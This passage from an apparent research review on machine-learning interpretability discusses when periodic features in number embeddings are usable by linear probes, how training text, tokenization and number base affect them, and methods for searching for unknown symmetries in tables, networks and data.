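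They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that power at the relevant frequencies is necessary for this but not sufficient. A small example shows why. Give the numbers from 0 to 9 the values

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5

The values average 3 for the odd numbers and 2 for the even numbers, so the spectrum has power at period 2. But 1 and 2 have the same value, as do 3 and 4, so no threshold separates odd from even. The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are. A probe also needs the members of each group to lie close together, at least in the directions that separate the averages.

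This happened when Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than a transformer did, but probes trained on it did no better than guessing. Adding connections that let information skip layers improved the probes' scores. Word2vec scored 29.3 for the last digit, between the original LSTM and the transformer, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

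To find out what in the text made the difference, they retrained the transformer on altered versions. Every version produced nearly the same spectrum.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
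| Sequences of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random according to overall frequency | about 0 |

In the last row, every number is drawn at random, so no number appears with any word more often than chance, and the numbers' entries in the co-occurrence matrix M* are all zero apart from sampling noise. The theory of Karkada and colleagues then predicts no periodic arrangement, and the probes find nothing usable. But the spectrum still has peaks, so they must come from the frequencies of the numbers, which M* divides out. Before inferring a symmetry of co-occurrence from a spectrum, researchers should check that the spectrum changes when the words are redrawn in this way. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays also show peaks without usable features.

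Fu and colleagues call features that a probe can read "functional", but a probe doesn't show that the model uses them. They do report that the model trained on the original text learned to add long numbers markedly faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. However, the second model had seen no useful information about numbers, so the difference in speed may not be due to the periodic features. Fu and colleagues also count Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from a spectrum. This seems unfair, since Nanda and colleagues showed that deleting individual frequencies from the network's output raised its error.

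In models trained only on addition, the useful features depended on how the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, divided up the numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer allows at most three digits per token. To add nine-digit numbers, the model has to produce each three-digit piece of the answer as

(aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

The task is addition modulo 1,000, and probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect on models trained with either of two optimisers. When Fu and colleagues limited the sums to 999, so that every number fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around. The probes then stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. Whether a task has a cyclic symmetry can therefore depend on how it is presented to the model.

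The number base also mattered. After training on addition in base 15, probes worked well for periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, while addition modulo 16 can't be split. This can't fully explain why networks learn circles, because they also learn them for addition modulo 113, which doesn't split because 113 is prime.

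### Searching for an unknown symmetry

We could guess the symmetry group for the months from the calendar. When there is no such clue, a method has to search for transformations that leave something unchanged, such as a table of statistics, a network's outputs or a whole dataset.

One way to find the symmetries of a table is to try every rearrangement of the words and keep those that change the entries least. Four seasons have 24 rearrangements. Eight of them, the four rotations and four reflections of the ring, leave the original table unchanged. After the entry for winter and spring rises to 0.4, only two of these eight still fit exactly. Each of the other six changes two pairs by 0.2, while each of the remaining 16 rearrangements changes four pairs by at least 0.6. A search with a suitable tolerance would therefore recover all eight symmetries, and with them the order of the seasons, from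 the table alone.

Testing every rearrangement doesn't scale well. Twelve months have 479,001,600 rearrangements, only 24 of which are symmetries of the ring, so a longer list needs a shortcut. Sets of equal eigenvalues can help narrow down the possible groups. A large search also makes accidental fits more likely. Storan and colleagues compared a handful of candidate groups and checked their fits on held-out chorales. A search through millions of rearrangements would need that check even more.

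For a trained network with output f(x), suppose a small transformation moves the input from x to x + tAx, where A is an unknown matrix. The output stays the same, to first order, if

∇f(x) · Ax = 0

for every input x. This is the Lie derivative that Gruver and colleagues used to measure equivariance, except that they chose the transformation and here it is the unknown. Every input gives one linear equation for the entries of A, so standard linear algebra can find the matrices that come closest to satisfying all of them.

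For example, let the input be a point (x, y) and the output x² + y², and write the rows of A as (a, b) and (c, d). The condition becomes

ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² = 0

It holds at every point only if a = d = 0 and c = −b, which gives the matrix of a small rotation. The calculation finds this rotation without our specifying it in advance.

The method is harder to apply to pictures. A 32 by 32 grey picture is a list of 1,024 numbers, so A has more than a million entries, and in practice a researcher would have to restrict its form. Small steps also never turn a picture into its mirror image. Some solutions to the equations are worthless. If the corners of every picture are black, for example, any matrix that uses only the corner pixels is a solution, and if the network ignores its input, every matrix is a solution. Text is harder still because there is no small step from one token to another.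 One can apply the method to activations instead, but a change in the activations that doesn't affect the output need not correspond to any change in the text.

Searching the data alone requires even stronger assumptions. Suppose that in a list of people's heights, the tallest height is replaced with the shortest, the second tallest with the second shortest, and so on. The list still contains the same heights, so this is a symmetry of the data, but it reveals nothing about height. If arbitrary transformations are allowed, every dataset has symmetries like this. A search is meaningful only when it is limited to some family of transformations, such as linear maps or movements of pixels, and the choice of family already determines much of the answer.

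Erdogan and Lucic specify the group for their equivariant SAEs, which then learn the matrix for a quarter turn. Fel and colleagues don't need to specify a group for their block-sparse featurizers, but the loop of curve orientations they found doesn't by itself show which transformations move points along it.

Dyer and Kording warn that jPCA, a technique for finding rotations in neural recordings, has found rotations that weren't there. One way to guard against this is to leave some words out of the search, then use the rotation it finds to predict their positions. For example, a rotation found from ten months can be tested on the other two, whose positions the search could not have fitted.
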